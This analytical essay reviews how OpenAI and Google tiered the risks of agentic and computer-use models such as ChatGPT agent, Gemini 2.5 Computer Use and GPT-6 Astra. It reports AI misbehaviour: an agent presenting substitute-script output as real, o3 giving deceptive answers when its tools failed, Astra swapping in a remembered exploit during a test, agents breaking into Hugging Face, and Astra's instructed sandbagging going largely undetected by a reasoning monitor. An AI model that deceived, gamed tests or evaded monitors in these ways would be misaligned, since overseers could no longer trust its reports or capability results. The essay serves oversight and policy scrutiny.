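Stein-Perlman also observed that OpenAI had not discussed misalignment for ChatGPT agent, although it had tested some earlier models for deceptive or scheming behaviour. Whether this omission broke OpenAI's own rules depends on an unclear passage in its framework.

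The passage is about long-range autonomy, one of the research categories, and says that OpenAI will "require a 'misalignment' safeguards report" if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category. Taken literally, this would cover the agent once OpenAI treated it as High in biology. But the sentence appears in a column headed "Potential response", and OpenAI added that it would decide how the category should affect its governance as the category matured, so the requirement may not have been in force. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* tentatively suggests another reading, that the requirement applies only to models that have long-range autonomy as well as a High rating.

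The main table of thresholds is clearer. It requires misalignment safeguards only for models that are High in cybersecurity, so the omission was not a clear breach. However, if the requirement depends on long-range autonomy, OpenAI needed to know whether the agent had it. The company published no test of that ability, even though the product's main selling point was completing long tasks by itself.

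OpenAI could have built at least a partial argument from evidence it already had. The agent had failed the unaided network attacks, and its terminal could do little on the internet. OpenAI had also trained the agent to ask for permission before consequential actions. The agent asked in 91 percent of test cases, which OpenAI considered an underestimate, and in essentially all tests involving payments. The company presented these measures as protection against hidden instructions and honest mistakes. They would be weaker protection against a misaligned model, because the model decides when to ask.

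SecureBio's finding that the agent had passed off the output of substitute scripts as real also deserved a follow-up. In August, OpenAI reported testing for this kind of behaviour by disabling a model's tools or making them return errors. It classified 61 percent of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 11 percent for GPT-5's reasoning model. OpenAI did not include ChatGPT agent in the comparison, although the agent belonged to the o3 family and depended on tools more than either model.

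### Tools, progress or readiness

This commentary doesn't establish why the tier changed in July. Three explanations are plausible: the agent's tools made it more dangerous, the underlying models had improved, or OpenAI finally had the safeguards that a High rating requires. The system card contains some evidence for each. GPT-5, which OpenAI released three weeks later, on August 7, helps distinguish between them.

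OpenAI gave GPT-5's reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, the same biological designation in nearly the same words. In its more detailed explanation, OpenAI gave readiness for future updates as its main reason and did not repeat its July argument about cumulative progress.

OpenAI also rated GPT-5 High, although it lacked the agent's combination of browsers and terminal, which suggests that the combination was not decisive. GPT-5 could browse the web in ChatGPT, but so could o3, which had stayed below High. ChatGPT agent remained the best model at correcting laboratory procedures in the ProtocolQA test, and its search tools may well have helped, but the weaker GPT-5 received the same tier. OpenAI has since extended the rating to a fast chat model, as *GPT-5.5 Instant* reports. The tools may have contributed to the first High rating, but OpenAI did not need them to justify later ones.

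If recent progress had been decisive, GPT-5's reasoning model should have been noticeably better at biology than o3. SecureBio ran each model ten times on its question sets, using versions with safety training and helpful-only versions:

| Average score | GPT-5 reasoning model | o3 | GPT-5 reasoning model, helpful-only | o3, helpful-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology, text questions only | 46.0% | 44.8% | 40.6% | 40.4% |
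| Human pathogens | 53.7% | 58.3% | 42.9% | 46.0% |
| Molecular biology | 48.0% | 49.2% | 48.2% | 41.1% |
| World-Class Biology | 47.6% | 44.1% | 46.6% | 47.3% |

The newer model was ahead on some sets and behind on others, mostly by small margins. SecureBio also found that the two helpful-only models performed almost equally on a long virology design task. On OpenAI's own TroubleshootingBench, GPT-5's reasoning model beat o3 by one percentage point. So progress since April cannot explain why one model was treated as High and the other was not.

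The table also partly supports Stein-Perlman's doubts about elicitation. On the pathogen questions, both helpful-only models scored more than ten points below the versions with safety training, even though refusals were rare or absent. Removing the models' refusals may have damaged some of their knowledge or their ability to use it. A developer that tests only the helpful-only version, which is meant to reveal a model's full capabilities, could then underestimate the model.

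Progress over a longer period is a better explanation. By o3, OpenAI's models were close enough to the threshold that the company could not confidently say whether they had crossed it. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all began saying within about three months that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities. These companies had different products and safeguards, so the most likely common cause is a general improvement in models.

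But that does not explain why OpenAI rated the agent High in July and not o3 in April. The readiness of its biological safeguards is a better explanation. OpenAI had only early versions running on o3, but it had a complete system in place for the agent's launch and could reuse it for GPT-5. Gu similarly wrote that the framework had previously been about analysing capabilities and planning safeguards, and that the safeguards had now become "an operational requirement".

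The readiness of OpenAI's safeguards cannot be the whole explanation either. If available safeguards had been the only requirement, OpenAI could have given the rating to its fast chat models in August 2025, but GPT-5.5 Instant was the first model in the Instant line to receive it. The company still seems to have reserved the rating for models it thought might be dangerous. Most plausibly, years of progress brought the models to the threshold, the finished safeguards made it practical to apply the rating despite remaining doubt, and the agent's tools provided some extra evidence at a convenient time.

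OpenAI's framework presents the tier as a judgment about capability, so it should not depend on whether the safeguards are finished, even though it is reasonable to take more precautions once they become easier. Nothing published shows that OpenAI kept o3 below High because its safeguards were not ready. But a developer without finished safeguards has a strong incentive to place a borderline model below the threshold, since a High rating would delay the launch. Outsiders cannot tell whether that incentive affected the decision unless the developer publishes in advance which results would lead to a High rating.

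## October 2025: Google places a computer-use model outside its framework

Google released the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model as a public preview on October 7, 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic had given each of their computer-use models a tier, sometimes by carrying it over from another model, but Google decided that its framework did not apply. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025) explains in one sentence that the model was "not in scope for a Frontier Safety Framework assessment" because customers could use it only through the Computer Use tool, which limited it to controlling browser and mobile interfaces.

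### The product

Google built the model by training Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, to control interfaces. Like Anthropic's first computer-use model, it used screenshots to operate a computer that the developer supplied. Google had optimised it mainly for web browsers and did not yet support control of a whole desktop. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of everyday tasks on real websites, it scored 69.0 percent, compared with 61.3 percent for OpenAI's Operator.

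According to Google DeepMind's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* (2025), versions of the model were already running in Google's products, including the browsing agent Project Mariner and parts of AI Mode in Search.

### The argument, premise by premise

Google stated two premises, but its conclusion needs a third:

- Customers can reach the model only through the Computer Use tool.
- Through that tool, the model can only operate browser and mobile interfaces.
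- A model that can only operate such interfaces cannot cause the severe harms that the framework covers. (Google left this premise unstated.)

Elsewhere in the card, Google said it was relying on the ethics and safety evaluations it had reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its sentence about the framework did not mention those evaluations, but they would have supported a better argument. Google had already assessed Gemini 2.5 Pro, and training a model to click on buttons is unlikely to teach it virology or hacking. Google could also have noted that the September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires an assessment before the first external deployment of a new frontier model, and that the computer-use model was a specialised version of an existing one. Google would then have given the model an inherited determination, as OpenAI did for the o3 version of Operator.

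If the computer-use model had inherited Gemini 2.5 Pro's result, it would have been below every Critical Capability Level. According to the AI Agent Index's *Gemini* entry, Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could produce detailed technical knowledge about biological, radiological and nuclear topics, but that no Gemini model "consistently or completely enables progress through key bottleneck stages". Gemini 2.5 Pro also stayed below the levels for AI research and instrumental reasoning. Google tested instrumental reasoning as a warning sign of deceptive behaviour.

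The model came closest to reaching one of Google's levels in cybersecurity. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that it crossed the alert threshold for one of the two cyber levels, "Cyber Uplift Level 1", but reached neither level. An alert threshold is set below the level itself, and crossing it indicates that a model may be approaching that level. Google tested the model with hacking challenges of undergraduate, graduate and professional difficulty, and with eight challenges covering reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and avoiding detection.

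So even the better argument has a gap in cybersecurity, because a small gain matters more when a model is already near a threshold. It also has a gap in manipulation. Google had added a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation only two weeks before the launch, and the AI Agent Index does not list manipulation among the risks for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If Google had not tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for manipulation, it had no result to apply to the computer-use model. Interface training let the model contact people who had never chosen to talk to a chatbot, though it probably didn't make the model more persuasive.

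### How much a narrow interface limits

Google's conclusion was probably right for biological weapons. The interface makes it harder to extract something like a laboratory procedure, because the model normally returns one action at a time instead of the page of text a chatbot would give, and a separate safety service checks each action before the developer's software executes it. The model also offered no biological knowledge that customers couldn't already get from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

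But typing is one of the permitted actions, so a user could ask the model to open a blank online document and write the procedure there. This would be slow, and Google's filters might stop it, but the interface would allow it. Developers could also add custom functions to the standard list of clicks and keystrokes. Google's announcement does not limit these to interface controls, so a developer could presumably add one that runs a command on the computer. The premise that the model can only operate interfaces would then be false.

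The bigger problem with the unstated premise is that a browser is a general-purpose tool. People use browsers to send email, move money, write code in online notebooks and administer servers. The first version of Operator could often complete most of the steps for renting a server, and Google's model scored higher than Operator on ordinary web tasks. Google's own launch announcement describes controls to stop the model from harming a system's integrity, compromising security, bypassing the CAPTCHA tests that keep out bots, or controlling medical devices. A model could attempt any of these with only clicks and keystrokes. None of them is a catastrophe by itself, but the list is hard to reconcile with the idea that a browser confines a model to harmless work.

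Google also treated a restriction on the model as if it were a lack of ability. Flynn and colleagues define a Critical Capability Level by what a model could do "absent mitigation measures". Offering a model only through one tool is a mitigation, because Google can lift the restriction and a thief who stole the weights could ignore it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers mitigations in a separate chapter from the capability assessment, and the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists "limiting affordances", or restricting what a model has the means to do, as a possible safeguard. The restriction belonged at the end of an assessment, as a reason to accept whatever risk remained.

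Google might reasonably reply that its definition covers "models or systems", and that the system it sold was the model with its tool. In that case, Google should have assessed that system.

The ruling does not depend on how capable the model is. If Google had used the same tool to offer a model that could break into well-defended networks, both stated premises would still be true, and the model would still be out of scope. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use was probably below every critical level, but the evidence for that is the assessment of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google left out of its reason for the ruling.

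### The same product under other rules

| Rules | Does the product need a review? | Probable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Google, October 2025 | No | No determination |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Probably, because computer use is a significant new feature | Below High, inherited from the base model |
| Anthropic's reasoning of October 2024 | Not necessarily, but Anthropic carried one out anyway | ASL-2, with a separate argument for each area of risk |

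Under OpenAI's exemption for fine-tuned models, Google's computer-use model might not have needed extra safeguards. Someone would still have had to decide whether the tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro covered an agent with a browser, and the cyber alert would have made that decision harder. OpenAI had answered a similar question for the first Operator by adapting two of its tests to be done through a screen.

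Two of Anthropic's three arguments apply fairly easily to Google's model. Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed at important stages of weapons work, so making its knowledge easier to apply would not have added much risk. Tests of programming and research would also probably have given early warning of dangerous autonomy. Anthropic's cyber argument is harder to reuse because it relied partly on the model being weak at hacking. Gemini 2.5 Pro had set off an alert, so Google would have needed to say more than Anthropic did.

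All three approaches would probably have allowed the launch. Under OpenAI's or Anthropic's, however, the company would have made a claim about the model's abilities that later evidence could contradict. Google made no such claim, so if an outside tester had shown in November that the model was good at breaking into networks through a browser, the finding would not have contradicted Google's ruling.

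Two weeks later, on October 21, 2025, OpenAI released a comparable product, the web browser ChatGPT Atlas. In its agent mode, ChatGPT clicks and types for the user. OpenAI does not appear to have stated a risk tier for Atlas. It most likely relied on its July determination for ChatGPT agent, which it was treating as High in biology and had found to be below High in cybersecurity.

Inheriting a High rating is less worrying than inheriting a low one, because the safeguards should come with it. OpenAI would only have had to check that its filters worked in the new setting. The inherited cyber rating is more open to question, because the two products run in different places. ChatGPT agent worked on a virtual computer, while Atlas runs in the customer's browser, where they may be logged in to their email and their employer's systems. But those logins mainly put the customer at risk and do little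 to help an attacker break into anyone else's network, so a new cyber test would probably not have changed the tier.

### Outside reaction

Almost no one seems to have commented publicly on Google's decision. The AI Agent Index describes the computer-use model's safeguards, but its account of Google's risk evaluations is based on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It does not mention that Google had declared the newer model outside the framework's scope.

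In April, Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published* reported that Google planned to release a fuller safety report "once per model family". Kevin Bankston, an expert on AI governance, thought this might mean that Google would stop publishing separate results for fine-tuned versions. He considered that dangerous because a fine-tuned model can behave very differently from its base model. Six months later, Google released a fine-tuned model without separate frontier results.

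In August, British lawmakers accused Google of a "troubling breach of trust" over the late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and complained that the first card had no substantive detail about external evaluations. According to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), a spokesperson replied that Google's models undergo rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". Google was defending how it tests its models, but it has apparently not explained publicly how it decides which products are exempt.

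### Computer use moves into the general models

The reasoning behind the ruling stopped applying once Google put computer use into its general models. *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash* (Quiros, 2026) announced on June 24 that computer use was now a built-in tool, which developers could use to build agents for browsers, phones and desktops. Gemini 3.5 Flash also writes text and code, so it is not limited to interface controls.

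Google had already placed Gemini 3.5 Flash under its framework in May. It relied on its assessment of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had reached no Critical Capability Level (CCL). Google found that Gemini 3.5 Flash had no meaningful new capabilities relevant to the framework and concluded that the model was "unlikely to reach any CCLs" (Google DeepMind, *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, 2026). Because earlier Gemini 3 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro (ConductAtlas, *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*), had crossed the cyber alert threshold, Google ran additional cyber tests on Gemini 3.5 Flash and found it below the critical level.

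Computer use appears in the card only as a benchmark result. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 78.4 percent on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the desktop test that Anthropic had used in 2024. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 76.2 percent, and the similar scores support Google's decision to let one model inherit from the other. They do not show what either model could do for an attacker by operating a screen, and Google did not say whether any of its frontier tests, including the extra cyber tests, involved operating one.

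The June announcement does not mention thresholds. In November, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page still listed May 19 as the date of the last update to the Gemini 3.5 Flash card, so Google apparently added nothing to the card when it released the tool. Google's framework did not require an update. Under the April 2026 text, Google reassesses a later version of a model if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if Google believes the gain could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. A new tool for an unchanged model does not clearly count as a new version.

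The rule does have one good feature. Google compares each version with the last one that went through a full assessment, not simply with the previous release. This makes it harder for a series of small gains to carry a model over a threshold unnoticed, which was the concern behind OpenAI's High rating for ChatGPT agent. Google's recent determinations fit the rule:

| Model | Card published or updated | Determination | Basis |
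|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | October 2025 | None | Out of scope |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | Unlikely to reach a critical level | Assessment of the more capable Gemini 3 Pro |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | Unlikely to reach a critical level | Assessment of Gemini 3.1 Pro, plus cyber tests |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | No tracked or critical level | Its own evaluation |
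| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | No tracked or critical level expected | Evaluation of Gemini 3.7 Flash |

Google's developer guide, *Computer use*, recommends Gemini 3.8 Flash for computer-use tasks. It also explains how to switch off some of the tool's safety policies, such as the one covering changes to data. In October 2025, Google had treated this kind of restriction as a fixed limit on the model, but developers can now change it with one line of code.

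### Tracked Capability Levels and Gemini 4

Google added Tracked Capability Levels to its framework on April 17, 2026. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, this was the only version of the framework that Google published without a press release. The new levels mark risks that are significant but not severe:

- A model reaches the weapons level if its help to people with low to medium resources creates a material risk of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack causing significant harm.
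- A model reaches the stealth and situational awareness level if it can learn enough about its surroundings, and evade basic oversight well enough, that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

Google requires less of a model at a tracked level than at a critical one. At a tracked level, the company must assess the risk remaining after safeguards, and an internal governance body must accept that risk before a public release, but staff do not have to write a safety case. For a model at the stealth level, Google also repeats the assessment periodically and includes risky uses inside the company in it.

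The stealth level matters for agents because an agent with a browser or a terminal has many more ways to investigate its surroundings or get around a monitor than a chat model does. The level is also precautionary, because Google has to act when it cannot rule out the danger. However, Google ties the level to the model's reasoning ability, so a new tool would not by itself cause a model to reach it.

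Google has no tracked level for cybersecurity, where computer use is most directly connected to severe harm, and relies on the alert threshold instead. When a model crosses that threshold, staff analyse how close it is to the critical level and prepare a response. If they judge that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the response may include changing the alert threshold. That is sensible if the threshold was too cautious, but it also allows Google to move the threshold as models improve.

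Google published the *Gemini 3.5 Flash* card a month after adding the tracked levels, but the card did not report on them. By the time Google DeepMind published the *Gemini 3.8 Flash* card, Google was reporting both kinds of level together.

Gemini 4 Argon, which Google documented in October 2026, also supports computer use. Its safety report is far longer than the cards for the Flash models. Google assessed Argon against the critical levels for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, and against tracked levels for weapons and loss of control. It had outside testers examine the model in each of the three misuse areas and tested how well the model's safeguards resisted jailbreaks. Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, although the model was automating some parts of the work.

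None of the report's headings on mitigations or misuse mentions computer use. The closest topic is in the alignment assessment, where Google looked for specification gaming (following a task's literal instructions while defeating its purpose), cheating and overreach. An agent that overreaches takes actions its user never asked for, which can do much more harm when it controls a desktop.

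## 2026: OpenAI's general models with computer use reach High and then Critical in cyber

OpenAI built computer use into a general model three months before Google did. Through 2025 the company had offered it in separate products such as Operator and ChatGPT agent. GPT-5.4, released on March 5, 2026, was OpenAI's first general-purpose model with native computer use. It was also the company's first general-purpose model to launch with safeguards for High cyber capability. OpenAI had already given the same rating in February to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, which suggests that native computer use was not what pushed GPT-5.4 over the threshold.

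### The tests behind the High rating

OpenAI chose its cyber tests by looking at past attacks that had caused severe harm. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), each attack required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection. The company used one benchmark for each skill.

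OpenAI used professional-level capture-the-flag challenges to test how well GPT-5.4 could find exploits, and the model solved 88 percent of them within 12 attempts. To test consistency, OpenAI used CVE-Bench, in which a model has to find and exploit flaws in real web applications. OpenAI withheld the source code and any description of the flaw. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 86 percent of single attempts, somewhat below GPT-5.3-Codex.

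The cyber range, which had grown to 15 simulated networks, tested whether a model could carry out an attack from start to finish. A model passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 scenarios and GPT-5.4 passed 11, compared with 8 for the older GPT-5.2-Codex. In the summer of 2025, ChatGPT agent had rarely completed an exercise on two machines, and OpenAI had rated it below High in cyber.

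The company acknowledged that all three tests were easier than real attacks. The range, for example, had no defenders to notice and respond to an intruder. OpenAI therefore considered strong results on all three necessary but not sufficient for High. GPT-5.4 reached every "canary threshold", a score beyond which the company could no longer rule High out, so OpenAI rated it High "even though we cannot be certain that it actually has these capabilities".

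The High rating was therefore conservative, as it had been for ChatGPT agent in biology. Results from Irregular, an outside company that tests the offensive cyber skills of AI models, are consistent with this. GPT-5.4 solved 5 of Irregular's 11 long attack scenarios, up from 1 for GPT-5.2. But GPT-5.4's average success rate was only 11 percent, so a typical attack would have needed about nine attempts. It also succeeded in only 48 percent of attempts at evasion exercises, which makes repeated failures riskier for an attacker who is trying to avoid detection.

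### Whether computer use contributed

The evidence points to coding skill as the reason for GPT-5.4's High cyber rating. GPT-5.3-Codex received that rating first and scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on two of the three tests. OpenAI also ran the capture-the-flag challenges on a Linux machine with no display, so GPT-5.4 attacked its targets by typing commands, as earlier models had. Its ability to read a screen and move a mouse could not have raised its score on those challenges.

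OpenAI's account of the launch has a short section on computer use, which covers when the model should ask a person for confirmation. OpenAI previously trained a single confirmation policy into its computer-use models. With GPT-5.4, developers could write their own policy, within limits set by OpenAI. The company did not mention the feature in its case for the High rating.

After testing a later model, GPT-5.5, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly concluded that hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in areas such as autonomy and programming, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

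Computer use could still add to a model's ability to carry out a cyberattack. OpenAI listed phishing and the use of false personas among the skills that capture-the-flag challenges leave out. Both involve email and websites designed for people, so a browser would be most likely to give a model an advantage there. The tests could show that GPT-5.4 might be High without computer use, but they could not measure how much more dangerous computer use made it.

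GPT-5.4's High rating in cybersecurity made autonomy relevant again, because OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment for models with that rating. The company acknowledged that such a model might succeed in sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company if it could also pursue a goal for a long time. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.4 had the required autonomy or inclination. It relied on TerminalBench, a test of work at a command line, and on its observation that similar models tended to lose track of their goals during internal use. This was more than OpenAI had published about ChatGPT agent, but the evidence was indirect, and the company had promised in 2025 to study this ability directly.

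### GPT-5.4 mini and second thoughts about biology

On March 17, OpenAI released a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, and rated it below High in every category. The reason for the cybersecurity rating is unclear. The model solved 81 percent of the capture-the-flag challenges and 83 percent of CVE-Bench, not far behind the full model, which OpenAI rated High. OpenAI published no cyber range results for the smaller model and did not explain the decision.

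OpenAI explained its reasoning about biology much more fully, and that reasoning affects how to read the 2025 ratings. It cited the randomised laboratory trial in which novices with language models completed a series of virology tasks no more often than novices with only the internet. OpenAI called the trial "compelling evidence that GPT-5 in fact did not reach High capability". Because GPT-5.4 mini performed much like GPT-5 on biological tests, OpenAI concluded that it was also below High. OpenAI kept the High rating for its later and stronger models.

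A precautionary rating should be open to this kind of correction, and a laboratory trial is better evidence than a set of questions. But "compelling" is too strong, because the results don't rule out a large effect. The researchers estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely across the tasks, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes more than doubling a novice's chances. OpenAI did not discuss ChatGPT agent, but the same reasoning might well apply to it, since its biological scores were close to those of o3 and GPT-5.

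### From August 7 to September 3

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's strongest released model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it rated High in cybersecurity. In July, OpenAI agents running a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to better isolate and monitor its systems. The pause affected some training for Astra, an unreleased model that was not involved in the break-in.

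On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It based this conclusion on internal tests from the previous few days and expert assessments. The company imposed stricter isolation, limited the model's access to networks and tools, encrypted its weights, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training. It also said government agencies and selected safety organisations would test the model.

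On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating for Astra, the first model it had placed at that level. It judged that the safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of release, and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders had almost four weeks' notice that the model might be Critical, but they got most of the evidence and the details of the safeguards only on launch day.

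### The evidence for Critical

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) draws on automated tests, long exercises supervised by OpenAI's experts, and an assessment by Irregular, which published its findings separately in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench Pro | Find flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in browsers | 79.1% | 85.4% |
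| SRE-Bench | Work out how a program functions without its source code, within four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit software resembling parts of OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Attack real software and devices that contain no planted flaw | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Carry out a long attack with many stages | 27% | 59% |

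Astra had a modest lead in finding flaws in browser software and a much larger one on Sandbox Bench, where it also had to turn a flaw into a working attack. It scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, in which models are given known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and must write exploits for them. OpenAI suspected this score was inflated. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one from its training, and used that instead.

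To avoid this problem, OpenAI assembled 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra's success rate fell to 31.5 percent, still far above the 5.5 percent of GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released later in September. During the test, Astra also found two flaws that nobody had reported and used them in its attacks.

The strongest evidence came from the supervised exercises. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system and asked it to break into each. The supervising experts could stop the model for safety reasons and check its results, but could not suggest ideas or steer it away from dead ends.

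Astra built a complete attack on the browser in 29 hours. The experts found that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra needed less than 12 hours to find previously unknown flaws in the operating system and use one to give an ordinary user full control of the machine.

These results closely match the part of the Critical definition about a model finding and exploiting unknown flaws without human help. But the definition also requires success against "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI described only two. Irregular tested without internet access and found new flaws in a common database system, a mobile phone and a browser's JavaScript engine, though it had switched off the browser's sandbox, an important layer of protection. Astra solved none of the seven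 hardest FrontierCyber challenges, and Irregular concluded that its capabilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

This result is compatible with OpenAI's finding because the two organisations tested different targets under different conditions. OpenAI let Astra use the web, run at its highest reasoning setting, and divide the work among up to 64 copies. "Fully hardened" may also be a stricter standard than "hardened". The rating was reasonable, because success against a current browser and an operating system is serious evidence and Astra might do better with more time. Deciding how many systems count as "many" is still a judgment, and OpenAI did not say what threshold it used.

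OpenAI wrote that Astra meets the Critical threshold, which is a firmer claim than it made about earlier models. It had treated ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.4 as High because it could not rule out that they had reached that level.

### "With the right tools and access"

In the April 2025 framework, the first condition for Critical describes a "tool-augmented" model. OpenAI omitted "tool-augmented" when it restated the condition in August and September 2026, but its plain-language summary still describes what Astra can do "with the right tools and access".

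In the supervised exercises, Astra worked through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with the tools of a security researcher: debuggers, disassemblers (programs that turn compiled software back into readable instructions) and the target's source code. OpenAI does not list operating a screen among these tools, and the browser was mainly a target to attack.

If a tier is defined by what a model could do with suitable tools, a developer cannot lower it by selling the model without them. In May 2025, OpenAI cited the lack of a terminal as one reason to keep the o3 version of Operator below High, and in October 2025 Google placed a model outside its framework because customers could use it only through a narrow tool. Neither argument would work well under such a definition.

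By the same reasoning, adding computer use to a product is unlikely to raise its cyber tier if the original tests were thorough. The tests of Astra were more thorough than those of any earlier OpenAI agent, at least for attacks on software. OpenAI covered the model's behaviour in browsers and office programs separately. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the seven most important points about the launch, with the Critical rating first and safer browsing sixth.

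OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on September 22 and rated both High, below Critical. They belong to the same family as Astra and use the same types of training data, but their lower tier reflected weaker measured hacking skill, as each succeeded on only one of the 22 Sandbox Bench targets.

### The promise to halt development

Under the April 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It does not appear to have revised this clause before August. In late May, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In its August statement, it defined Critical almost as it had in 2025, and it mentioned no revision there or in its September 1 statement. This evidence is not conclusive,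 since OpenAI could have kept the definition but changed what it must do when a model meets it.

On August 7, OpenAI paused only the internal Astra activities that did not yet meet its new security requirements. It held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer. It restarted the biggest of these on August 28, four days before it confirmed the Critical rating, and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on September 1. The earlier two-week pause was a response to the Hugging Face incident, so it cannot count as compliance with the clause.

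Whether this broke the promise depends on when the clause took effect and what "specified" means. If the clause applied only once OpenAI had confirmed the rating, the company had its safeguards ready by then. If it applied as soon as OpenAI could not rule out Critical, the company could still cite the list of controls it published the same day. A stricter reader would reply that OpenAI should have stopped until it had determined which measures would be enough, because a list of measures is not a standard. OpenAI did not explain its interpretation in either statement.

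The lenient reading is defensible, but it leaves the clause with little force. Under it, a company could satisfy its commitment to halt by publishing a list on the day it discovers the problem, and would never have to halt for more than a few hours. The clause also depends on how early the company tests. OpenAI found strong signs of Critical ability only after staff were already using Astra internally, so some of the development the clause was meant to control had already happened.

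OpenAI delayed its work and substantially changed its safeguards. It had to protect against both misuse by customers and harmful actions by Astra itself. In a set of cyber jailbreaks, which test for customer misuse, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reserved the most sensitive abilities for members of Daybreak Blue, a programme for security professionals whose identity it had checked. Astra completed 92 percent of these members' requests for a demonstration exploit, compared with 2.4 percent of ordinary customers' requests.

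OpenAI extended a monitoring system it had developed for internal use to all customer use of Astra with tools, except on one older programming interface where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. The system reads the model's reasoning and actions, and can pause or end a conversation when it detects serious unauthorised behaviour. It runs alongside the agent without approving each step first, so a harmful action may happen before it intervenes. An agent's tools therefore largely determined where the safeguards had to apply, though they had little effect on the tier.

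### Biology and self-improvement

OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology and chemistry and found it below High in AI self-improvement. For biology, OpenAI published a numerical threshold for every test, which addresses some of the criticism of its 2025 decisions.

| Test | Relevant tier | Indicative threshold | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | High | 31% | 63.1% |
| Correcting published laboratory procedures | High | 54% | 45.4% |
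| Tacit knowledge | High | 80% | 90.0% |
| Correcting unpublished laboratory procedures | High | 36.4% | 63.5% |
| Predicting whether a modified gene-therapy virus will assemble | Critical | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| Predicting how mutations change a human protein | Critical | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Predicting which animal cells bat coronaviruses can enter | Critical | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Predicting how a bacterial virus and its surroundings evolve | Critical | 9.40 or lower | 12.58 |

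On the four High tests, these scores count each refusal as a correct answer, so that refusals learned in safety training don't mask the model's capability. Without this adjustment, Astra would have scored 63 percent on tacit knowledge, below the threshold. OpenAI called the High rating precautionary and said further laboratory trials might change it. The Critical thresholds are provisional, and three of them rest partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

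SecureBio's test results are some reason to expect further progress. Astra was the first model SecureBio had seen generate usable protein designs within the limits of its test. When asked to rebuild biological AI models from published papers, Astra produced versions that reached 83 percent of the originals' performance, compared with 69 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both tasks require an agent to write and run software over many steps, so coding skill contributes to biological capability even if operating a screen does not.

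OpenAI tested for AI self-improvement with tasks such as diagnosing faults in its own research experiments that had taken staff hours or days to solve. Astra scored 78 percent on that test, better than GPT-5.6 Sol but below the company's threshold for High.

A finding that a model is below a threshold is reliable only if the model performed as well as it could. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to hide the fact, a monitor reading its reasoning detected this on fewer than 11 percent of the questions Astra had deliberately got wrong. The same monitor detected it almost every time with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that if Astra were to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". OpenAI had no evidence that Astra had done so in the tests that set its tiers, but the problem weakens the self-improvement finding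 and the finding that Astra is below Critical in biology. It does not affect the Critical cyber rating, which is based on what Astra demonstrably did.

### Dots

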